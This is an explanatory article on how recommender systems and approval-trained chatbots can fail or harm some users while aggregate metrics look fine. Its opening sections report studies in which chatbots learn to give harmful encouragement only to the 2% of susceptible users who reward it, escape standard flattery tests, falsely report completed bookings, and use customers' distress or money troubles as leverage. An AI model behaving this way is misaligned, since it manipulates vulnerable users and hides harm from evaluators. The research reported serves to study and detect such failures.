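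The researchers then made the personal-support conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still advise everyone else well. It distinguished them by background details, such as signs that a user depended heavily on the chatbot. The researchers report that this did not require an explicit description of the user as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, just as showing niche items only to niche users earns the most engagement once a platform can identify them.

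Overall checks can easily miss such behaviour. If a model mistreats 2% of users in every conversation and never mistreats the rest, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing no mistreatment. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and abusive language, and the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as before training.

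They also tried two remedies during training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved the test scores but had little effect on the harm, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting that a booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

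The users were simulated, and the researchers had programmed the susceptible ones to reward bad replies. The experiment shows that if some real users do the same, and the model can recognise them, ordinary training on approval is enough to produce targeted harm. It doesn't show how many real users would reward bad replies. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in larger models from a different developer, so a quirk of the first model is unlikely to explain the result.

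OpenAI reported that its 25 April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said this may have contributed, along with other changes. OpenAI had tested the update with a small share of users and judged it by aggregate measures, including those same ratings.

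*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love Reactions". The version optimised most strongly for them overused affectionate farewells, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot tuned for engagement. The twelfth won 70.7% of comparisons scored by a model trained on user traffic, but a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The developers took this as a sign that they had over-optimised the proxy, and limited the win rate to 65% for later versions.

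These cases confirm that real feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but none of them shows a chatbot singling out vulnerable people. The developers of the social chatbot noticed their problem because average engagement fell. A change that harmed 2% of users while pleasing them would not have caused such a fall, so the developers would not have detected it that way.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that included Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over important personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the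 user was severely vulnerable, and the risks were higher in those conversations.

In a separate sample of rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the classifiers had found a moderate or severe risk, and also when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that seemed to go against their values, which they often said they regretted. People therefore seem to mark down harm they notice but approve of some harm they don't. However, Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same people would have rated a better reply, and those who leave ratings may differ from other users. The study also doesn't show that training on feedback caused the risky replies.

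More recent models can use what a person reveals about themselves, at least when following a business's instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. In one, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

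Jiang and colleagues found that 14 of 15 models promoted the option that the business wanted, and that 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. They measured this by comparing messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. Among the nine models with openly available weights, mentioning money trouble increased the use of the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more than the matching statement did. For anxiety, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more exposed to this than others, and those who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less exposed.

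The cause here is an instruction from the business, not training on approval, so the study does not confirm the mechanism that Williams and colleagues found. But it does remove one possible doubt about that mechanism by showing that most of the models could recognise a susceptible person from one sentence. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies under any of the instructions.

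## Does the harm grow when recommendations change what people like?

Most of the users described so far have tastes that stay the same. Zobel and colleagues assume this too, although they took their bandit set-up from a study of changing tastes, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). In that study, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modelled a user whose interest in an item rises or falls each time the system shows it, and asked how strong or weak that interest could become.

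### How a click feeds interest

In the model, the user's interest in item *a* at step *t* is a number μₜ(*a*), which can be positive or negative and has no upper or lower limit. An item can be a single film or a whole category. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), so it is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1. After each list, the interest in every item shown changes by a fixed step δ(*a*):

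μₜ₊₁(*a*) = μₜ(*a*) + δ(*a*) after a click

μₜ₊₁(*a*) = μₜ(*a*) − δ(*a*) if the user ignores the item.

Suppose the step is 0.01 and the user starts with an interest of 1. Clicks are more common than refusals, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. After 100 showings, the chance of a click is about 83%, and after 500 it is above 99%. If the user's interest starts at −1 instead, the chance falls below 1% after 500 showings.

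Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They define two versions, using the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items:

- Weak degeneracy means that lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ with probability 1. Interest eventually passes any distance you name, but it may come back.
- Strong degeneracy means that lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ with probability 1. Interest moves away and never returns.

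Their theorems concern an item that the system shows repeatedly. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that, for some threshold μ∘, interest has some chance of rising whenever it is at or above μ∘ and some chance of falling whenever it is at or below μ∘. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size, and that for some ε > 0 the average change is above ε when interest is very high and below −ε when it is very low. Interest then tends to +∞ or −∞.

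We learn little from weak degeneracy because its conditions are so mild. Suppose a click lowers the user's interest, because one film satisfies their curiosity, and ignoring an item revives that interest. Interest then tends to return to zero. With a step of 0.005, it would stay within about 0.2 of zero nearly all the time. The theorem still applies, because a long enough run of chance events will eventually push interest past any limit.

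About half the items in the study's simulation behave like this, because Jiang and colleagues drew each δ(*a*) at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They write that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity, but their strong theorem supports this only for items with a positive δ(*a*).

### Why better predictions can speed the drift

The simulation had 100 items, lists of five and 5,000 steps, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared five recommenders by how far interests moved per step. From fastest to slowest, these were:

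1. the Optimal Oracle, which serves the items with the largest δ
2. the Oracle, which has the user's exact current interests and serves the five highest
3. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record and serves the highest draws
4. UCB
5. random serving.

An accurate model recommends the items the user is most likely to click. Those clicks raise the user's interest in the items, so the model keeps recommending them. A less accurate model spreads its recommendations over more items, so the user's interest in each one changes more slowly.

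This argument relies on what Jiang and colleagues call the surfacing assumption, that the items a user is most interested in eventually include those in which their interest grows fastest. The Oracle can violate it by settling on the user's first favourites. When the researchers added a little random noise to its scores, the drift sped up, because the noise uncovered items in which interest grew faster. More noise slowed the drift down again. So exploration, which prevents some of the failures described earlier, can make this one happen sooner.

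A more accurate recommender may also influence people more, because they trust it more. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people rated songs after seeing whether a recommender predicted they would like them. Their trust depended on how accurate the recommender had been, and the more they trusted it, the more a prediction of dislike lowered their ratings.

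### Why drift alone is not harm

The speed of drift measures how much a user's tastes have changed, not whether the user is worse off. Both can be calculated from the simulation's rules. The table shows the share of served items that the user would like in the long run, judged by their tastes at the start and at the end. These figures are not in the paper.

| Recommender | Speed of drift | Liked, by starting tastes | Liked, by final tastes |
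|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Fastest | 50% | 50% |
| Oracle | Second | About 71% | Almost 100% |
| Random | Slowest | 50% | 50% |

The tastes of the Oracle's user drift fast, and the user does very well by both standards. The best possible list for their starting tastes would score 72%, so they have lost almost nothing. The Optimal Oracle ignores what the user likes when it chooses items. The user starts with negative interest in about half of those items and grows even less interested, but the Optimal Oracle keeps serving them. Jiang and colleagues say that this rule maximises clicks in the long run, but under their assumptions the user ends up ignoring half the list.

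The calculation counts only liked items. Someone who valued variety would be miserable with the same five items for 5,000 lists, however much they clicked. Interest grows without limit in this model, but its effect on behaviour is limited, because once the chance of a click is 99%, further growth in interest can add at most one percentage point.

### New items and lost interest

If the system shows each item only a limited number of times, interest in that item can't grow without bound. The system can't keep to such a limit forever with a fixed pool, because it would have to show some item infinitely often. The pool therefore has to grow at least in proportion to time, although the system may still not use the new items.

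Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps. When the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, serving items at random stopped the drift and UCB nearly stopped it. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow in proportion to time. The drift continued under both oracles at every growth rate tested, because the oracles kept choosing the same kind of item.

The remedy has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. In the fastest-growing version, five new items arrive per step, exactly enough to fill each list. UCB always serves unseen items first, so it would never show anything twice. In this model, a user's response to one item gives no information about any other, so the system could not use anything it learned, and the user would like only half of what they saw. The remedy is also hard to apply if users' interest is in categories rather than individual items, because a streaming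 service can't keep adding genres the way it adds films.

People also lose interest in things without any influence from a recommender. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) added a probability *q* that interest resets at each step, and found that this limits the drift even with a fixed pool. With complete resets and an average step of 0.005, their bound on average interest is 0.005 × (1/*q* − 1). If interest resets once in 100 steps, the bound is about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of a click. If it resets once in 1,000 steps, the bound is about 5, which corresponds to a 99% chance. The conclusion that interest drifts without limit is therefore fragile, but the limit may be too high to matter.

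### Narrower behaviour without narrower tastes

A person can choose an ever smaller range of items even if their tastes haven't changed, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) showed in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, but they prefer items near the top of a list. An item in tenth place has only about 16% of the appeal it would have in first place.

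After ten start-up rounds, the researchers retrained each recommender every round on all the choices users had made so far, many of them influenced by its own earlier lists. They measured how many items similar users had in common and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices. Every recommender except the random one raised the overlap above the ideal level without a matching gain in utility. When they trained the systems only once, the effect was mild and soon faded.

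Users with lower utility relative to the ideal generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the system describes these users' tastes poorly and steers them towards other people's choices. This fits the earlier results on niche users, but it is a correlation. Poor descriptions of users' tastes could cause both the low utility and the overlap. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to account for the system's influence raised utility and reduced the overlap.

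### Recommendations that lead elsewhere

Drift can also change what people look for outside the recommender. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a service that never recommends harmful content. A user who rejects its suggestions picks something for themselves from everything available, some of which is harmful. The chance of harm is then

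(1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) × (harmful share of the user's own picks).

If tastes are fixed, the second factor is fixed too, so the list that gets the most clicks also causes the least harm. Adding a harm penalty to the system's objective then doesn't change which list is best.

This no longer holds when recommendations change users' tastes. Suppose a service can recommend a violent thriller, which 80% of users accept, or a gentler film, which 75% accept. Users who decline choose something themselves, and 10% of those choices are harmful. Recommending the thriller then leads to harm 2% of the time, and recommending the gentler film 2.5%. But if months of thrillers raise the harmful share of users' own choices to 30%, while gentler films lower it to 5%, the thriller leads to harm 6% of the time and the gentler film about 1.3%, which makes the thriller a much worse choice.

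Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious fix can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The fix is to work out where the user's tastes will settle, choose the best list for those tastes, and repeat. Each round treats tastes as fixed when choosing the list, so the penalty for harm again has no effect.

One experiment tested a policy that accounts for drift in users' tastes, which were estimated from film ratings on MovieLens. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". The table shows the averages for 100 simulated users.

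| Policy | Action: clicks | Action: harm | Sci-fi: clicks | Sci-fi: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for drift | 81.0% | 5.5% | 81.2% | 3.7% |
| Best for starting tastes | 77.8% | 7.1% | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Random film | 48.7% | 16.2% | 38.5% | 12.9% |

The policy that ignored drift did less than half as much harm as random recommendations, because it kept more users away from their own picks. The policy that allowed for drift got more clicks and did less harm. In these tests, the harm came more from planning for tastes that users would not keep than from pursuing clicks.

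Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, describe a more direct route. They object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. In their simulations of a matrix factorisation system, between 0.1% and 1% of 100,000 items were problematic. Users already inclined towards such items became increasingly likely to see one, however rare the items were, because the system reached them through ordinary items with similar features.

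They also prove that the system's estimate of the user's preferences never settles, and that the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step. These results depend largely on the assumption that the user always reacts slightly more strongly than the system predicts, in whichever direction the prediction points. A system that keeps correcting its estimate will then follow the user towards the extremes.

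Kalimeris and colleagues then tried a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. They cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these people and left them unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, people in the first group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

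The researchers conclude that this kind of echo chamber can give users a negative experience. The result does show that the original ranking served more of these videos than was good even for engagement. But the experiment didn't measure satisfaction or tastes. People may have been bored by the repetition without any change in what they like.

### Do real people's preferences move?

Two recent studies tested political views, which are easier to survey than tastes in film. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, this had limited effects on opinions. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the earlier simulation. Participants watched for an average of 23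 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about drift over months.

In a longer study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. For users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account.

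Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so it continues to influence their chronological feed. That would be a lasting change of the kind the models describe, although it worked partly through the accounts people followed. The evidence for persistence is indirect, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Party identity, hostility between parties and well-being did not change significantly in either direction.

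### By whose preferences is the user worse off?

If a feed changes someone's views but not how satisfied they are with life, whether it has harmed them depends on whether we judge by their earlier or later views. Using a user's earlier self as a baseline raised the same problem. If we judge by the later views, a system can even do better by making people easier to please.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose checking whether a new recommender would change users' preferences before an operator releases it, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model uses each user's history to estimate their preferences at the next step, assuming a rule for how preferences produce choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it recommend a list, use the model to simulate the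 user's choice, add the list and choice to the history, and repeat.

Carroll and colleagues then score the items the user chose against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed under a random recommender, which the paper calls "natural". The penalised version of a recommender maximises the sum of the three scores. They test this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever is convenient, and compare systems that look only one step ahead with systems that plan for long-term engagement.

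| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term system looks best when judged by current preferences and worst on the other two measures. Because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward changing people's preferences, the results show what can happen but not how often it does.

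The penalised system has the higher total, as expected, since it was trained to maximise it. The ranking depends on the weights. If current preferences counted for more than about 73% of the total, and the other two shared the rest equally, the unpenalised system would have the higher total.

An operator would have to rely on the learned model, which overestimated how well the worst system performed. When Carroll and colleagues trained the systems on simulated choices, the model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, although the true total was 3.36, but it still ranked the two systems correctly.

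Neither alternative standard is neutral. Judging a recommender by people's initial preferences counts every acquired taste against it, even a love of opera that someone develops after a year of good suggestions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system should not try to keep people as they are. Their ideal standard is the preferences a person would develop if they could access and take in all content, and they use the random recommender as a substitute.

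But random recommendations also change what people like. In the model from *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), they make everyone's preferences converge on the same point, while aggressive personalisation divides users into groups with different favourites. Under the "natural" standard, a recommender that preserved someone's unusual taste could therefore appear to have distorted that taste.

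Another approach is to let users decide. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), researchers at LinkedIn showed people the political interests that a news recommender had inferred from their behaviour, and let them change the settings. Most got less extreme news, but some chose more extreme news. Many moved from one end of the political range to the centre, and then saw a less varied mix of views. These choices deserve more respect than clicks, because people made them knowing what the system had inferred. But they still reflect people's current preferences, which the recommender may already have changed.

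## Can the system find out that it is failing someone?

According to Zobel and colleagues, failures like the ones they simulate are "undiscoverable (by automatic means)". This could mean that the metric the system optimises does not reveal the failure, which is true of some of their simulated users. It could also mean that nothing in the system's data reveals it, so no analysis of those data would help. Whether this stronger claim is true depends on what the system records and which lists it tries, and a platform can change both.

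### What the system's own figures show

The user who likes only category 90 is a clear case of the weak version, because the system's estimate reaches its maximum of 20 while the true reward falls to zero.

The common safeguard of showing a few random lists and comparing their clicks with those on the learned lists would not help. A random list includes category 90 one time in five, and the user stops clicking when they reach it. With lists in label order, random lists would therefore average 19.65 clicks, against 20 for the learned lists. The learned lists would look better, although only the random ones ever contain a film the user likes.

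The weak version does not hold for the user who wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia. Their clicks measure satisfaction correctly, so the metric falls towards zero when the wanted films run out. Comparing learned lists with random ones would also reveal the failure, because it would show that learning had brought no gain. But the clicks would not show that the system could do better if it recorded each film's country.

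### When two users leave the same records

Suppose two users respond to every list in the same way, but only one is satisfied. Any estimate of satisfaction based on their records must be the same for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will help.

Suppose one user wants films from three countries and another likes a random half of the films in every genre. If the system records only genres and clicks, their records follow the same probabilities. A service that recorded countries could predict which films the first user will like, but no service could do this for the second. The system's records therefore can't show which user a better service could help.

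In the two-selves model, too, content that holds a user's interest can produce exactly the same session lengths as content that keeps them there by impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms also look at how often people visit and how they react to breaks. The table applies these ideas to the earlier example, in which each item is worth 6, under two assumptions. The value of the user's time elsewhere varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 from day to day, and a break always returns control to the reflective self.

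| | Holds interest | Compulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average session length | 11 items | 11 items |
| Utility per visit, if time elsewhere is worth 1 | 49 | 1 |
| Days on which the user visits | 100% | 59% |
| Chance that a break ends the session | 10% | 90% |

The last row applies if the platform inserts breaks before a small random sample of items, but never before the first item of a session. The records are identical only while the platform ignores visits and never interrupts anyone.

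But someone has to interpret the extra data. A person who visits on 59% of days may just be busy. Kleinberg and colleagues note that conclusions from a design change depend on the designer's intuition about how the change affects users, which can't come from the data alone. Comparing the same people before and after a change is safer. If their sessions get longer while their visits become rarer, the content has probably become more compulsive.

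### Testing the click model

The strong version is false for the user who likes category 90, because their clicks break the system's assumptions in a way a routine test could detect. *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models* (2018) describes the simplest click model, in which items attract the user independently and the chance of a click depends only on the item.

Suppose the system shows its lists in random order, and the film the user likes is sixth of 20. The user clicks on the first six films and ignores the other 14. If position made no difference, those six clicks would be equally likely to fall in any of 38,760 arrangements, only one of which puts them all at the top. This single list is therefore strong evidence against the model, and the test works even if nobody anticipated a user like this.

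Lists in label order make the test harder, because some categories always appear near the bottom. The system can still compare lists that contain category 90 with lists that don't. The user always clicks on category 95 when category 90 is absent and never when it is present. Under the system's model, the presence of one category should not affect clicks on another.

These tests need lists that contain both category 90 and something below it. Once category 90 has dropped out of the learned lists, the user clicks on everything in them, just as someone who liked every film would. Only exploration brings the category back. If the system explores 10% of the time and uses label order, about one list in 58 contains what the tests need. If exploration fades, such lists become rarer. If it stops, the system no longer runs the lists that would reveal the problem, so the strong version becomes true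 of all future click data.

The test can also fail when the user is satisfied. Most people click more at the top of a list, so the simplest model would fail for many users whom the system serves well. The operator would have to adopt a more realistic model and test again.

A passed test also doesn't mean that the user is satisfied. The user described earlier opens most thrillers just to find out what they are. If those clicks don't depend on position or on the other films, they fit the independence assumption perfectly. The error is in how the system interprets a click, and no test of how clicks relate to one another can detect it.

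### What a different order can reveal

Varying the order of a list can also separate explanations that otherwise fit the data equally well. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example with four items and two rankings. It uses the position-based model described earlier, where an item's click rate is its appeal times the chance that a user looks at it, and assumes that everyone looks at the first position.

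| Place | First ranking | Clicks | Second ranking | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

A must appeal to 90% of users and B to 80%, since each has been in first place. But C could appeal to all users if 40% of them look at third place, or to half of them if 80% look there. Both explanations fit every number in the table, so no number of extra clicks on these two rankings would show whether C belongs above or below A and B. One new ranking with C in first or second place would be enough to tell.

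Oosterhuis also proves a limit on a large family of correction methods, which adjust each click for how the system displayed the item and then average the results. Unless the operator controls how the lists vary, these methods can guarantee correct estimates only if the chance of a click rises linearly with the item's appeal. This holds in the cascade model, where users consider items one at a time, but not if users look at the whole list and choose one item in proportion to its appeal, because making an already appealing item more appealing then adds few clicks.

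For methods that instead fit a full model of clicking, he found no simple, general way to check in practice whether the estimates are correct. An operator with unlimited data and a model that fits it well can therefore still not know whether the estimates reflect what users like.

### Return visits and random ratings

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits to separate impulse from real value. Their model assumes that an impulsive session makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a useful one has a longer effect. The rate of visits at time *t* is

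λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(*t* − *t*′))],

where the sum runs over past visits at times *t*′, and μ is the rate without any of them. For each past session, α₁ is the expected number of extra visits it triggers through impulse, and α₂ the number it triggers through usefulness. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, with β₁ the larger.

Suppose the impulsive effect fades over about two hours (1/β₁) and the useful effect over about five days (1/β₂). If each triggers the same number of extra visits, counting visits won't tell them apart. But half of the impulsive returns come within about 1.4 hours, while half of the useful ones take longer than about 3.5 days.

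Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough visit data will determine both the fast effect and the slow one. In tests on synthetic data, recommending by the estimated usefulness gave users much more utility than recommending by engagement. But calling the slow effect "usefulness" is an assumption, because a habit that brought someone back every day for months would also look like lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use.

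Ratings provide a more direct check if people rate items that the system did not choose for them. In the Coat dataset, 290 people gave 6,960 ratings of coats for training and another 4,640 ratings of randomly chosen coats for testing. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) used the dataset to test a model trained on the training ratings, which were unrepresentative. On similarly unrepresentative test data, the model appeared to find 70% of the positive cases, but on the randomly chosen coats it found only 22%. However, its positive predictions were correct more often on the randomly chosen coats (66%) than on the unrepresentative data (45%).

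A small random sample can still miss a rare taste. The test set has 16 ratings per person. If someone likes only one item in a hundred, 16 random items have about a 15% chance of including one they like.

### What A/B tests leave out

Platforms usually use an A/B test to decide whether to adopt a change, showing the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another. The comparison gives only the average effect. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) considers a test in which half of users click under each version. This result could occur if the change affected nobody, or if it made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop.

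The test can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part, because it never shows how the same person would respond to both versions. Kallus proves that the share of users who lose can be calculated exactly only under special conditions, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics would respond identically to one of the versions.

But the data do limit how large or small that share can be, and dividing users into groups can narrow the range. Within a group, let *a* be the share who click under the old version and *b* the share who click under the new one. The share who would click under the old version but not the new one is at least *a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size.

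| Users | Old version | New version | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 90% | 60% | 30–40% |
| Light users | 10% | 40% | 0–10% |
| Everyone, using the groups | 50% | 50% | 15–25% |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 50% | 50% | 0–50% |

The average effect is zero, yet at least 15% of users are worse off. An operator that knew nothing about the groups could not have been sure that anyone was. The method can't identify which individuals are worse off, and it helps only if the recorded characteristics are related to how people respond.

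Unlike in Kallus's setting, the same person comes back to a recommender many times, so an operator could alternate between versions for each user and compare that user's own results. With 100 lists under each version, a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of lists that get a click would usually stand out from chance. This works only if one version does not affect how people respond to the next, which is doubtful when recommendations change tastes or lead people to follow new accounts.

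All of these methods depend on measuring the right outcome. An audit of individual session lengths would count the users hurt by the suspenseful videos as the ones who benefited.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Averages also change when people leave. Suppose a service measures satisfaction perfectly, and 90 of its 100 users score 0.8 while the other 10 score 0.1. The average is 0.73. If the ten dissatisfied users quit, it rises to 0.80, even though the service hasn't improved for anyone. People may also leave without complaining. *From Clicks to Trust* (2026), an American Express engineering post about recommendations, observes that users tend to disengage quietly.

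Zobel and colleagues mention this problem but leave it outside their study. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that continually gains and loses users. One unit of new users arrives each period. In the case described here, the service gives half of them recommendations of quality 0.75 and the other half recommendations of quality 0.25. A user leaves in a given period with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*), where *q* is the quality they receive and *e*, which the service can't observe, is their tendency to stay for other reasons.

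In the long run, the well-served half of arrivals make up three-quarters of the users present, because they stay longer. Average quality is then 0.625 among current users but 0.5 among new arrivals. A dashboard that covers current users will overstate how well the service treats the people who try it.

Ma then considers a new algorithm that raises quality for the badly served group from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to 0.70. The last row of the table is a further calculation from his figures.

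| | Before | First period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, users present | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Number of users afterwards | 7.11 | 7.14 | 6.86 |
| Average quality, new arrivals | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

An A/B test lasting one period would show higher quality and fewer departures, but in the long run both the number of users and the average quality they receive are lower than before. This happens because the badly served group responds quickly to its large improvement, while the small loss to the well-served group takes many periods to add up. If a period is a month, the number of users stays above its old level for about half a year.

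Ma treats this as a harmful change that passes its test, which is right for a company that wants more users. But the change seems better judged by the last row, where the average person who tries the service is better off. The people whom the service was failing get much better recommendations, and the others get slightly worse ones. The change looks harmful in the long-run figures largely because people who leave early have little weight in them.

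The same formulas imply that a small improvement for the well-served group adds nine times as many long-run users as an equal improvement for the badly served group. An operator that corrected its tests by forecasting the long run, as Ma recommends, would therefore have more reason to neglect the people it serves worst.

Ma also suggests dividing users by how likely they are to leave, which would at least make the badly served group visible. Another option is to follow everyone who joined in a given month and keep those who quit in the count. In the example with 100 users, the report would show that ten had left and that their last average score was 0.1. The operator would learn this only after the ten had left, and the report would miss anyone equally dissatisfied who stayed because their friends were there.

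## What has been measured on real platforms?

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. People who received the clips watched more. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the campaign accidentally corrected a mistake in what the recommender had learned about its users.

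### A sleep campaign that increased viewing

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. From 29 April to 6 May, the system added a bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder clips whenever one of these users was on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a clip had appeared in that user's feed, so it could place at most one clip in a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half from the campaign group and half from the rest.

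About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Averaged over the whole campaign group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, or a little over two minutes a day for a typical user. If the entire increase came from people who received a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use nearly doubled. Overall use stayed almost 1% higher in the six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

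Luo and colleagues' explanation resembles the earlier example of a recommender that stopped serving documentaries after one unlucky film. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected too few responses to correct its estimate. The campaign showed those users the content anyway, their responses entered the training data, and the system kept serving related videos after the bonus ended.

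Some of the evidence fits this account well. The mix of videos in people's feeds changed and stayed changed, and the categories that grew tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. In nearly every category, people also watched a larger share of what the system showed them. The short-video ranking does not control live-stream viewing, which did not change, so the campaign probably hadn't just made people like the app more.

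The account also implies that the largest changes should be among users who were already seeing a moderate amount of celebrity content. The system has little left to learn about users it already shows a lot of this content, and it may have good reason to show others almost none. Luo and colleagues divided users into five equal groups by the share of celebrity videos in their feeds before the campaign. The last column below converts their results into videos, assuming a feed of 400 a day.

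| Earlier exposure to celebrity videos | Share of feed without the campaign | Relative change in share | Extra celebrity videos per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 5.9% | −0.05% | −0.01 |
| Second | 2.4% | +1.13% | +0.11 |
| Third | 1.6% | +1.71% | +0.11 |
| Fourth | 1.1% | +0.62% | +0.03 |
| Lowest fifth | 0.7% | +0.62% | +0.02 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the effects are tiny, about one extra celebrity video every nine days in the groups that changed most. None of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The breakdown also covers what the system served during the campaign week, not how long people watched, so it does not show which users accounted for the extra viewing.

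Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the feed rose by 3.9% and that of anime by 2.5%, but that of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. If the system had just learned that users liked celebrities, it should have increased celebrity videos most. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who had started staying up later might get more of whatever the system shows at night, even if it had learned nothing new about them. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix, but that argument is weaker if the mix depends on the time of day.

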